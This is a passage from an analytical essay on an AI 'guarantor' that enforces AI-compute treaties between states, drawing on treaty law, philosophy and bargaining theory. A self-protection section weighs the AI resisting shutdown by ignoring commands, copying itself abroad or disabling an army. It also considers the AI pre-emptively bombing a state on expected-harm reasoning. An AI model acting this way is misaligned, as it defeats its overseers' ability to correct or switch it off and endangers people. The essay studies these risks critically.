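Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states mostly sign treaties they would find easy to keep. They imagine a school official who hears few mistakes from an orchestra with a reduced budget and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary, without noticing that the orchestra has switched to easier music. A high rate of compliance may likewise show only that states avoid demanding promises. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of a two-period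 trade war can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent one can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal as the cuts get deeper.

The A-B treaty demands a lot of both states, which would race without it, so the evidence from modest treaties gives little assurance that A would comply without being threatened. Chayes and Chayes themselves say that nobody can prove a general tendency to comply, and that they assume it as a useful starting point. They would also expect stricter standards where security is at stake.

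The Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union built in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, provides evidence for both sides. The treaty required such radars to stand on the edge of the country, and this one was 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes report speculation that the Soviets had first tested American reactions with radars up to 400 kilometres inside the border, and that American silence encouraged them. That speculation favours deterrence. But the United States stayed in the treaty and kept pressing, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. A guarantor required to punish every proven breach might have ended a treaty that both governments still wanted.

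### Choosing a response

D's overrun was 2 × 10^25 operations. If a chip does 400 trillion operations a second, switching off about 1,600 of D's chips for a year would cancel that gain. D would still have the model, so the guarantor might also forbid D to use it, or demand that D delete every copy and then search for any that D had hidden. If the guarantor expected to catch only one such violation in five, it would have to switch off about 8,000 chips for a year to remove the average gain from cheating. A warning might be enough if D had reported itself. If A's soldiers surrounded the data centre, the guarantor would have to use force or give up.

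Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* provides a different remedy. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may end or suspend the treaty. A material breach means rejecting the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. This definition concerns the importance of the provision more than the size of the violation, so D's 20% overrun might release B from the cap altogether. The guarantor's finding could then start the race the treaty was supposed to prevent.

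Article 60 lets the injured state carry on with the treaty, as the United States did after the Soviet breach at Krasnoyarsk. A guarantor that had to punish every breach would take that choice away from B. The treaty could require B to complain before the guarantor acted, but A might then bully B into silence.

When a state answers a breach with measures that would otherwise be illegal, international law requires them to be proportionate. Under the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, this depends on the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights involved. Its commentary describes a dispute in which France wouldn't let an American airline change aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States answered by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. A tribunal accepted this although it cost the French more, because an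 important principle of American air policy was also at stake. The tribunal said that proportionality can "at best" be judged by approximation, and one arbitrator had serious doubts about the result.

Hungary wrongly abandoned its part in a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a shared resource. A guarantor would also have to weigh a breach against the response to it, for example a month of illegal AI training against the loss of chips that also run hospitals.

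The legal rule also conflicts with deterrence. Its purpose is to make the offender comply again, and the commentary treats punishment as outside that purpose. A penalty five times D's gain is hard to justify by B's injury alone. A and B could agree to harsher penalties in advance, since the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allow states to agree on special rules instead, but they would have to specify how harsh the penalties should be.

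### Iran in 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board of governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 governments abstaining, to find that Iran had broken its obligations to the agency's inspectors. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, much of it dating from the early 2000s or before. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel had prepared its attack well before the vote, so the finding can't have been the main cause.

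The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said a few days into the war that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Its board had found that Iran hadn't accounted for its past nuclear activities, which requires much less evidence than finding that it was making a weapon. Israel and the United States acted on their own judgment of the danger. If A and B let their guarantor decide both questions, they would need to keep the two standards of evidence separate, or proof of bad record-keeping might become grounds for an attack.

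The strikes also damaged verification. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors soon left the country. They could no longer check about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Britain, France and Germany then started the process that brought back United Nations sanctions in late September. A guarantor choosing a penalty would have to consider whether it could still verify compliance afterwards.

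### Fixed penalties or an open standard?

A and B could try to remove this judgment with a list of penalties. A state might get a warning for an overrun of up to 10%. For an overrun of 10% to 50% it might lose 2,000 chips for a year, and for anything larger it might lose 20,000. Both states would know the penalties beforehand and could easily see whether the guarantor was favouring one of them.

D would soon learn to stop at 9.9%. The list would also set the same penalty whether the cause was a broken counter or a plot, and whether the company confessed or lied. If D expected to earn more from a model than from 2,000 chips, it could break the agreement and accept the penalty. A and B could add exceptions for each of these cases, but Chayes and Chayes warn that precision creates loopholes, and that only a few experts may be able to understand or manipulate a very detailed text.

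*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes the other approach. For a proven violation, its council can require more monitoring, take hardware, call for sanctions or recommend military and cyber action, and the text doesn't match these responses to particular violations. That discretion would let a guarantor be lenient with an honest mistake. It would also give A little basis to object if the guarantor took 20,000 chips when 2,000 would have been enough.

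A sensible compromise would set a maximum penalty for each kind of breach and let the guarantor reduce it for stated reasons, such as prompt confession. Humans from both states could still decide whether to use force. Penalties should require a finding of guilt, because at the original settings two out of three penalties imposed automatically after an alarm would be wrong.

### What may the guarantor do to protect itself?

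A guarantor can't enforce anything if a party disables its sensors or cuts off its electricity. It could therefore claim that its job implies a power to protect itself. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1949, when it held that the United Nations has the powers essential to its duties, even if its charter doesn't mention them.

Hidden monitoring is the mildest example. Secret sensors would catch cheats who avoid the declared ones. They would also collect information that A never agreed to reveal, and if A found one, it would reasonably wonder what else the guarantor was hiding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* borrows a better rule from arms control, where states promise not to interfere with or hide things from each other's satellites and similar means of observation. A and B could protect the guarantor's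 declared sensors in the same way and treat any interference as a breach.

Pre-emption is harder to rule out. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might rationally attack the project before it was finished. A guarantor would face the same deadline if A were secretly building a system that could defeat it. Under the earlier formula, if the guarantor believes that A's escape would be 99 times worse than a wrongful attack, it should attack when the probability of guilt exceeds 1%. A single alarm in the original example puts that probability at 32%. A guarantor that minimised expected harm might therefore bomb an innocent state, so A and B would have to set a minimum standard of proof that it couldn't lower, however bad it thought an escape would be.

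The case for resisting shutdown depends partly on who orders it. If A and B both want the guarantor off, resisting would put its own view of the treaty above theirs. If A alone orders the shutdown while the guarantor is taking A's chips, the guarantor has a better case for refusing. But "refusing" could mean ignoring a command, copying itself to computers in another country or disabling A's army. A politician in A who campaigned to leave the treaty would also threaten enforcement, and a broad power of self-protection might let the guarantor act against her too.

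A and B could reduce the guarantor's need to defend itself by making large chip clusters depend on it. The chips might need a fresh digital permit every week, so that if A destroyed the guarantor, A's declared clusters would stop within days. The guarantor could then let itself be switched off without freeing A to race on those machines. The permits wouldn't affect chips that A had hidden, and a fault in the guarantor could shut down both countries' data centres at once. The two states would need an emergency permit for hospitals and power grids, and would have to decide in advance who could issue it.

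## Which agreements should count as freely made?

So far the guarantor has had only the compute treaty to enforce. If it does that well, people will bring it other promises. Suppose it receives these four. In a new treaty, B accepts a cap on training runs that is a tenth of A's. The presidents of A and B agree to keep each other in office. Developer D and a competitor agree not to train larger models for a year. And A declares that it will bomb C's ports unless C pays A a yearly sum.

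People made all of these commitments on purpose, but a guarantor that enforces every one will be helping an extortionist. If it enforces only the ones it thinks are beneficial, it will be making policy. A defender of the proposal therefore needs a rule that sorts commitments by how people made them, regardless of whether their content is wise.

### Signing under pressure

B signed the new treaty because A was six months from building an AI system that would let it dominate B. A offered to stop building it if B accepted the lower cap. In arbitrary units, B expected to end up with 30 under the treaty and 5 without it.

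Hobbes would have held B to its word. He argued in *Leviathan* that where no government exists, a prisoner who promises a ransom owes it, because he received his life in exchange. He also thought a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. This rule can help the weak, because if nobody could hold B to its promise, A would have no reason to make the offer, and B would be left with 5.

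But Hobbes added that someone who promises money to a thief has to pay only "till the civil law discharge me". Once a government exists, its law can cancel promises made out of fear. A guarantor strong enough to compel A and B would be in a similar position to that government, so Hobbes's argument doesn't settle whether it should enforce B's promise or cancel it.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume took a stricter view of consent. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he argued against the theory that people agree to be governed by staying in their country. He wrote that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language can't freely choose to leave, and that we might as well claim that a man carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the ocean. B's choice between 30 and 5 looks a lot like that man's.

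Hume's test would rule out too many agreements, though. A and B signed the original compute treaty because each was afraid of the race, and most peace treaties have at least one signatory with a terrible alternative. Hume called consent the best foundation of government but thought it so rare that there had to be another, and he didn't conclude that peasants owe their governments nothing. If the guarantor looked for another foundation for B's treaty, such as the good the treaty does, it would be back to judging the treaty's content.

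The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets a standard between those of the two philosophers. Under Article 51, a signature has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the representative personally. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. Hitler and Göring used both kinds of coercion in March 1939, when they got the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to sign his country over to Germany by keeping him up through the night and threatening to bomb Prague.

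Article 52 probably doesn't apply if A built its system lawfully and offered only to stop, but it might if A's negotiator mentioned what the system could do to B's air defences. The guarantor would then have to decide whether the remark was a threat and whether B would have signed without it.

At the conference that adopted the Convention, some governments wanted Article 52 to extend this protection to economic and political pressure. The conference left the article unchanged and adopted a separate declaration, printed in its Final Act (United Nations, 1969). The declaration condemns military, political or economic pressure to sign a treaty, but it doesn't make the resulting treaty void. If A had threatened to cut off B's chip supply, the treaty would still have been binding.

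The two sides disagree about whether A made B an offer or a threat, which depends on what A was entitled to do if B refused. If A had every right to build the system, then it was offering B something B wasn't already owed when it proposed to stop. But if racing to dominate a rival is wrong in itself, A was making a threat, because it demanded something in return for not doing wrong. A transcript of the talks can't settle whether A had that right, because the answer depends on how states ought to behave with AI.

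The Convention's procedure for escaping a treaty is also slow. A state that wants to escape has to notify the other party, and if that party objects, the two have a year to settle the matter peacefully. Only after that can either start a formal procedure, which is conciliation for most disputes and the International Court of Justice for a few. A state six months from dominance could reach it just by waiting. In the meantime, the guarantor would have to enforce the low cap or suspend it, and either choice might decide the contest.

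A complaint of coercion also never expires. A state that discovers fraud but keeps following the treaty loses its right to object. The Convention doesn't extend this rule to coercion, presumably because the pressure may last for years. B could obey the cap for two decades and then ask the guarantor to declare that it had never been valid.

### Who signs for whom?

The pact between the two presidents raises a different problem, since both signed gladly. International law makes it easy for them to commit their countries. Under Article 7 of the Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can sign without showing that anyone authorised them. A state can object that its president violated its constitution only if the violation was obvious and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. It can also object if the other side bribed its representative, but these presidents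 signed without a bribe.

Hume observed that ordinary people had little part in such arrangements. When a country passed to a foreign ruler by marriage or inheritance, its people were passed along with it "like a dowry or a legacy". Even in the English revolution of 1688, which his contemporaries admired for resting on consent, by his count a majority of seven hundred decided for nearly ten million people.

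Rulers have also made agreements to protect themselves from their subjects. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed at Troppau to reverse revolutions in other states, by force if necessary. The next year an Austrian army restored the king of Naples to absolute power. The arrangement broke down within a few decades as the governments fell out and revolutions spread, but a superintelligent guarantor might keep such an agreement in force.

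AI could make such a bargain more tempting. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so they have had to leave them something. If the AIs that run armies and negotiate treaties are loyal to leaders personally rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and make the settlement permanent. Every signatory would have consented, but whoever held military power at the time would have chosen the signatories.

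The guarantor could screen out some of these deals by refusing to guarantee secret agreements. The United Nations Charter already requires members to register their treaties, and they can't rely on an unregistered treaty before any UN body. Checking that a text is public takes no political judgment. But publication won't prevent such a deal between two presidents who control the newspapers in their countries.

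A rule that each legislature must approve the treaty goes further, but it requires the guarantor to decide which legislatures are legitimate. If the guarantor recognises only those chosen in free elections, it has taken a position on democracy, which A and B were supposed to be able to leave out of their dealings. If it accepts whoever controls the capital, a general who takes power in A by force can immediately sign treaties. Even an honest vote leaves out the people who will live under the treaty later.

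### Pacts at someone else's expense

State C is not a party to any of these agreements, but some of them could ruin it. Under Article 34 of the Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented, and Article 35 requires that consent in writing. A and B therefore can't bind C to their cap by mentioning C in their agreement.

A and B can do C a lot of harm without obliging it to do anything. Suppose they agree to buy all the advanced AI chips produced in the next five years. A and B each gain 5, and C loses 30 because it can't build the AI systems its hospitals and industries need. Article 34 doesn't protect C, because the pact requires nothing from it.

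The Convention has a stronger rule against a few very bad agreements. Article 53 makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. A plan to conquer C and divide its territory would fail this test, as would the secret protocol of August 1939 in which Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland. The chip-buying pact would almost certainly pass.

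The guarantor would find it hard to apply Article 53 mechanically, because the Convention doesn't list the peremptory norms. The International Law Commission listed eight in 2022, including the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture, but said the list was incomplete. France voted against the Convention in 1969, largely because it objected to this provision. Under Article 64, a new peremptory norm can also end a treaty that was valid when the parties signed it. If most of the world came to regard building superintelligence as an unforgivable danger, someone would have to decide whether that opinion had become a peremptory norm and whether it voided the treaty that created the guarantor, and the guarantor would be a poor judge of that.

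A broader rule against enforcing any agreement that harms outsiders would exclude the chip-buying pact, but it would also exclude the original compute treaty if the cap delayed a medicine that patients in C were waiting for. Nearly every important treaty hurts somebody who didn't sign it. The guarantor would need to know which harms C has to put up with and which ones wrong it, and it can't tell that from who signed.

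### A pause between developers

Developer D and its competitor describe their agreement as a safety measure. Suppose they earn 5 each while they race to build larger models. If both stop, they save money on chips and can charge more for the models they already have, so they earn 8 each, while their customers lose 10. Both companies consented without pressure, but an economist might still call the agreement a cartel.

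Cartels often fall apart because members cheat in secret and no court will hold them to their agreement. Lawmakers deliberately deny cartels this enforcement to keep them fragile. A guarantor that enforced any agreement between willing companies would make cartels far more stable.

In antitrust cases, American courts are especially suspicious of competitors who agree to produce less, and they have been reluctant to excuse such agreements on grounds of safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineering society that forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to weigh the argument that competition was itself harmful, and thought the engineers should take it to Congress.

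AI developers have also begun to worry about antitrust law. In 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. According to Lawfare, the companies fear that cooperating with competitors, even on safety, will bring an investigation by the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission. This fear can stop even cooperation that a court would eventually have allowed.

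Officials have offered little reassurance. According to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), the two agencies withdrew their guidance on agreements between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for views on a replacement only in February 2026. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted the United States to be a giant in AI, but also wanted to make sure companies followed the rules on sharing information and collaborating.

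Many people in the industry would prefer the government to take charge. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking it to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask for an immediate pause. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind all of them at once. Such rules would also ease the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a legal cap isn't colluding with its competitors.

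A neutral rule that works fairly well here is for the guarantor to enforce agreements between developers only with permission from the governments responsible for them. The guarantor wouldn't have to decide whether D's pause was a safety measure or a cartel, and elected officials could answer to the customers who lost out. The rule works less well when the companies are in different countries. If D is in country A and its competitor is in country B, A might approve the pause because it preserves D's lead, while B prosecutes its own company for joining. Requiring permission from both governments settles what the guarantor should do, but it lets either of them block a pause that the world badly needs.

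### Enforceable threats

A's declaration about C's ports is the hardest of the four to exclude for a principled reason, because the main thing a guarantor offers is the ability to make binding promises. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the value of that ability in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, for example, because it lets them make promises that others will rely on.

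Threats, like promises, depend on the ability to make credible commitments. Schelling observed that a person has to carry out a promise when it succeeds, but has to carry out a threat only when it fails, when doing so is unpleasant and brings no further gain. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* applies this to advanced AI systems, whose credible commitments could make agreements more stable and threats more effective.

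Suppose that if A bombs C's ports, C loses 30 and A loses 10. C can ignore A's demand, because once C has refused, A only loses by attacking. Now suppose A instructs the guarantor to take chips worth 15 from A if C refuses to pay and A doesn't bomb. After a refusal, A loses 10 by bombing and 15 by not bombing, so it will bomb. If A demands 20, C should pay, because it would lose 30 by refusing. No bombs fall and the guarantor never acts, so its records contain only a commitment that A kept.

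Before A made the threat, C could protect itself by committing never to pay, provided A knew about the commitment. This creates the same race to commit first that Bostrom feared in bargaining. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, adds that the race pushes each side to commit before it has learned much about its opponent. If both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, the result can be a disaster, as when two drivers heading straight for each other both throw away their steering wheels.

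Two AIs can commit to fighting each other even if both want only to punish bullies. In Kokotajlo's example, they define bullying differently, each using a respectable theory of bargaining. Suppose states A and B have 100 units of computing power to divide. A could use all of it, but B could use only 50. A's AI believes that each state should get the same fraction of the most it could use, which gives A about 67 and B about 33. B's AI favours the division that maximises the product of the two shares, which is 50 each. Each AI has bound itself to fight anyone who demands more than its own theory allows. A guarantor that enforced both commitments would force the two states into a war that neither wanted.

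Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but he argues that even very intelligent systems that see the danger may have reason not to wait. They would all benefit if everyone waited, but each can gain by committing before the others do, while it still knows too little to commit wisely. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that superintelligence could escape the problem. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the method might keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

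A trusted guarantor could make extortion easier by verifying threats as well as promises. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that when a commitment is hard to verify, the other side has to help check it, and the target of a threat has little wish to help. Threats may therefore be harder to make credible than promises. A kidnapper couldn't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract obliging him to kill his hostages. Simple automatic devices are an exception, and they suit threats better than complicated trades. But if a guarantor did the checking for everyone, an extortionist would no longer need the victim's help. The same essay discusses a central arbitrator that only verifies commitments and punishes nobody, and expresses the hope that even this arbitrator would come with some minimal rules against aggression, to prevent its use for extortion.

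### Only mutual agreements?

A natural rule is that the guarantor should enforce only agreements that two or more parties have accepted. It would then not enforce A's declaration, because C never agreed to it.

A can get round this by signing a contract with a friendly state, E. In it, A promises to bomb C's ports if C refuses to pay, and to give E chips worth 15 if A fails to carry out the bombing. A and E both consent, and C is in the same position as before. The guarantor could respond by refusing any contract that binds a party to harm an outsider. But that would also rule out defensive alliances, in which A and B promise to fight C if C attacks either of them.

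Most people can tell these two contracts apart. C can avoid attack by the alliance if it leaves its neighbours alone, whereas the contract with E makes C pay for safety it should have had anyway. The distinction relies on a view of what C is entitled to, which is easy to agree on when the threatened harm is bombing. Agreement is much harder if A and B threaten to stop selling chips to C unless it accepts their cap, because whether that is extortion depends on whether C has any claim to the chips.

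C might also give in and sign a treaty agreeing to pay A 20 a year to leave C's ports alone. The rule allows this because the agreement is mutual. The guarantor would have to rely on Article 52 instead and ask whether C signed because of a threat of force.

### When treaties conflict

Two agreements can both be valid but impossible to keep at the same time. Suppose A has a treaty with B that limits how much computation A can use, and then signs a treaty with C to build a medical AI that needs ten times that limit. B and C both want A to keep its promise to them.

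Hobbes held that an earlier covenant makes a later one void, because someone who has given a right away no longer has it to give. A machine could easily apply this rule, but it rewards whoever signs first. A and B could rush to divide the resources of space between themselves, which would void any later agreement between A and C about the same resources.

Under Article 30 of the Convention, if the same states sign both treaties, the later one prevails where they conflict. If the parties differ, each pair of states is bound by the treaty they share, so A owes B the cap and owes C the medical AI. The Convention doesn't settle A's responsibility to the state whose treaty it breaks. A court could let both obligations stand and order A to compensate C. But the guarantor controls the chips, so it has to either allow the run, which breaks the cap, or stop it, which denies C the medical AI.

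The guarantor could avoid many such cases by keeping a register of agreements and refusing new ones that conflict with old ones. B could then veto A's treaty with C, unless the original treaty specified which kinds of later agreement would override it.

### A list agreed in advance

The best reply to all these difficulties is that the guarantor doesn't have to solve them. States could agree on a short list of conditions before they know whose agreements it will exclude. For example:

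- The text has been public for 90 days, and each state's legislature has approved it.
- No party obtained it by using or threatening force.
- It imposes no duties on outsiders, and binds nobody to harm them except in answer to an armed attack.
- Any developers involved have their governments' permission.
- It doesn't conflict with an agreement already on the register.

The guarantor would apply these conditions much as a judge applies contract law. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce promises obtained by fraud or at gunpoint, and few people think this means judges decide what everyone should buy and sell. All the participants might also gain from a ban on extortion, since none could be sure of always being the one making threats.

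The list handles the four commitments tolerably well. It rules out A's threat to C and allows D's pause if the governments permit it. The presidents' pact fails if either legislature is willing to vote against its president. B's unequal treaty counts as freely made unless A threatened force, a result that Hobbes would accept but that would trouble Hume. The result also favours strong states, but the people who wrote the list chose it, so a defender can still say that the guarantor did not set the policy itself.

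Opponents can fairly answer that conditions such as "threatening force" will need interpretation when the stakes are highest. They can also ask who wrote the list. If only A and B did, they had little reason to protect C from being priced out of the chip market, and the list above includes no such protection. If every state had taken part, the talks might never have ended.

The list is also an agreement, and it can't be used to show that A and B accepted it freely. If A is months from dominance when the talks begin, A can insist on conditions that suit it, and B will accept them for the same reasons it accepted the lower cap. Hume thought that rulers paid least attention to the people's consent when establishing a new government. A and B would do better to settle the list early, while neither is clearly ahead, though at that point neither may feel much need for a guarantor.

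## What can a guarantor do when parties refuse to agree?

A guarantor has nothing to enforce until the parties sign something. It would remove one reason for not signing, the fear that the other side will cheat. But even states that are fully confident everyone will comply may fail to reach an agreement because they misjudge each other's limits, wait for each other to concede, or leave the burdens of an agreement to somebody else.

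### Hidden limits

Suppose A offers to pay B to close a large data centre. The closure is worth between zero and $1 trillion to A, and it would cost B an amount in the same range. Each state knows its own figure and considers every figure in the range equally likely for the other. Whenever the closure is worth more to A than it costs B, some price would leave both better off.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no voluntary procedure will always find such a price unless an outsider adds money. A benefits from understating how much it cares about the closure, and B benefits from exaggerating the cost. In this example, the best possible procedure realises about 84% of the available gains.

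In one procedure that does this well, both states submit sealed prices, and if A's bid is at least as high as B's asking price, they make the deal at the midpoint. In the best equilibrium, A bids two-thirds of its value plus $83 billion, and B asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $250 billion. If the closure is worth $600 billion to A and costs B $450 billion, A bids $483 billion, B asks for $550 billion, and they miss a deal that would have created $150 billion. They make a deal only when A's value is at least $250 billion above B's cost, so they miss about 44% of the deals that would have helped them both. These are the less valuable deals, so the states lose only 16% of the possible gains.

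A perfect enforcer wouldn't raise the 84%, because the theorem already assumes that both sides carry out whatever the procedure decides. An outside sponsor could raise it by putting in money, but to make every worthwhile deal happen, the sponsor would have to pay as much, on average, as the deals were worth.

A broker that knew B's true cost could do better. A superintelligence might estimate some of that cost from B's accounts and electricity bills, but it would find it harder to put a figure on how much B's generals value the data centre. A and B could also commit themselves to a procedure before either knew its own figure. In theory they could then realise all the gains, because a guarantor could stop a state from walking out if it later learned that the procedure would treat it badly. But both governments would have to sign before they knew what they might be giving up.

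### Waiting for the other side to give way

Reliable enforcement can even slow bargaining. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models a negotiation in which two states must settle on one of two deals before they can cooperate. Each prefers a different deal, and both go without the benefits until one gives way. They have little reason to bargain seriously if they expect any deal to collapse. But the better terms are worth much more when a deal is expected to last for decades, which gives each state a reason to hold out for them.

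Suppose a deal gives 1 a year to the state that gets its preferred terms and nothing to the other, and each state loses 5 a year while there is no deal. If both discount the future by 10% a year, Fearon's formula gives an average standoff of one year in the least efficient equilibrium. If they discount it by only 2%, the average is five years. Patience makes a deal easier to sustain once it exists, as in the repeated compute game, but it also makes states more willing to hold out for better terms.

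A guarantor could make this worse by widening the range of deals that would last. Fearon finds that lopsided agreements are hard to sustain without an enforcer, because the state that gets little is tempted to cheat. Suppose only splits between 60–40 and 40–60 could last without one. The states would then have less to fight over, and at a 10% discount rate the average standoff would last about ten weeks. If an enforcer could uphold a split of 100–0, the states would again be fighting over the whole amount, and the average would return to a year.

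Fearon's model allows only two possible deals. If states could instead propose any split and knew each other's costs, standard bargaining models predict that they would agree immediately. When the costs are secret, some equilibria again have long delays, because a state shows that it is tough by waiting.

His historical cases suggest that such waiting is common. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In June 1955 US secretary of state John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military production indefinitely, and that the United States shouldn't give up this bargaining power for little in return. Monitoring was also difficult at the time. Satellites had eased that problem by the time of the SALT talks, when the two sides mainly disagreed about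 which missiles to count and how many each could keep.

A and B could lower the stakes by signing for five years instead of fifty, but they would give up much of what a permanent guarantor offers. They could also ask the guarantor to close the talks on a fixed date and refuse to register any deal on the subject for some years afterwards. That deadline would be more believable than one the negotiators could extend. But if A and B settled a day late, the guarantor would have to reject an agreement they both wanted.

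### Ten states and a shared benefit

With more states, there is another difficulty, because each can benefit from a treaty that only the others join. Suppose ten states are each deciding whether to limit their AI development. A state that does so loses 4.5, but the added safety is worth 1 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten limit development, each gets 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, for a total of 55. A state that acts alone gets 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, so no state will limit development alone.

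If a guarantor makes every member keep its promise but can't make anyone join, the stable coalition has five members, who get 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 each. If one left, the other four would lose by acting, so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing. Each member therefore stays. The five outsiders get 5 each without acting. An outsider that joined would get only 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, so it stays out. The total gain is 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 5 = 27.5, half of what was possible, even though every member kept its promise.

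We can repeat the calculation with other costs.

| Cost of acting | Stable coalition | Gains achieved | Gains possible | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 | 30% |
| 4.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 55 | 50% |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 | 90% |

The coalition is largest when cooperation adds little value. When acting requires little sacrifice, a few states are willing to act on their own, and the rest can rely on them. The economist Scott Barrett found a similar pattern in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his models, a treaty could attract many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than each country acting separately.

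A coalition of five also depends on the states knowing which five will join. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000), Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson model what happens when they don't know. Everyone who joins the negotiations bargains perfectly, with no transaction costs and complete enforcement, but anyone may stay out. If all ten states in the example decide independently and in the same way, each has about a 12% chance of joining, and at least five join only about 0.3% of the time. A guarantor could help by publishing who has committed so far and letting states sign one at a time, although each state would then prefer to be one of those that could safely wait.

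### All or none

The ten states could write a treaty that takes effect only if all of them join. Each state would then choose between getting 5.5 and getting nothing, so each should sign.

If one state refuses anyway, the other nine get nothing by keeping to the clause and 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 each by dropping it, so they would rather drop it. The tenth state would then get 9 without doing anything, and if it foresees this, the clause gives it no reason to sign. The remaining nine can make the same calculation about the next state to refuse, and so on down to five.

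A guarantor could make the clause credible by forbidding the other nine states to sign a replacement treaty. If the tenth state believed that, it would join. But if the tenth state refused anyway, because of an election or a mistake, the guarantor would be blocking an agreement worth 49.5 in total that nine willing states were asking it to enforce. Its authority is supposed to come from the parties' choices, and here their later choice would conflict with their earlier one. A defender can say the earlier choice should count because the parties made it to bind themselves later. The guarantor would still need a rule about when members may release each other.

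Real treaties can usually take effect before everyone has ratified them. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals needed 11 ratifications from states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Several never have, so it still isn't in force.

### Experiments with optional punishment

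Laboratory evidence is more encouraging than these calculations. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk and colleagues had 84 people play 30 rounds of a game in which they could keep money or pay it into a shared fund. Before each round, everyone chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could pay to reduce each other's earnings. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but more than 90% did by the end. By then, its members contributed almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen to nearly zero.

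But each fund paid out only to its own group, so people who avoided the sanctions also gave up whatever the contributors produced. State C, by contrast, would be safer because of the compute treaty whether or not it signed.

Michael Kosfeld and colleagues came closer to C's situation in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). They put people in groups of four and let each decide whether to join an organisation that would make its members contribute everything. Outsiders could keep their money and still share the proceeds. The organisation formed only if everyone who had joined then voted for it. In one version, each unit of money contributed paid 0.4 to every person in the group. Leaving aside the cost of running the organisation, if three members contributed 1 each, they would each get back 1.2, while the fourth person would keep 1 and also get 1.2.

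Members often voted down organisations of this kind even though they would have profited from them, and most of the organisations that did form included all four people. Their dislike of being exploited worked like an unwritten all-or-none clause. It is unclear how far this would apply to governments. Voting down an organisation cost these people a small sum, but nine governments that thought their survival depended on a cap would probably accept the cap even with one free-rider.

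### The Baruch plan

The best-known attempt to create a strong enforcer of controls on a new weapon failed before there was an agreement to enforce. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. It would have taken away the veto over punishments, and the United States would have given up its bombs only after the international agency was working. Soviet territory would therefore have been open to inspectors while the United States alone had the weapon. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and deal with enforcement later. On 1 July the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll while the talks continued.

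The commission approved the American plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

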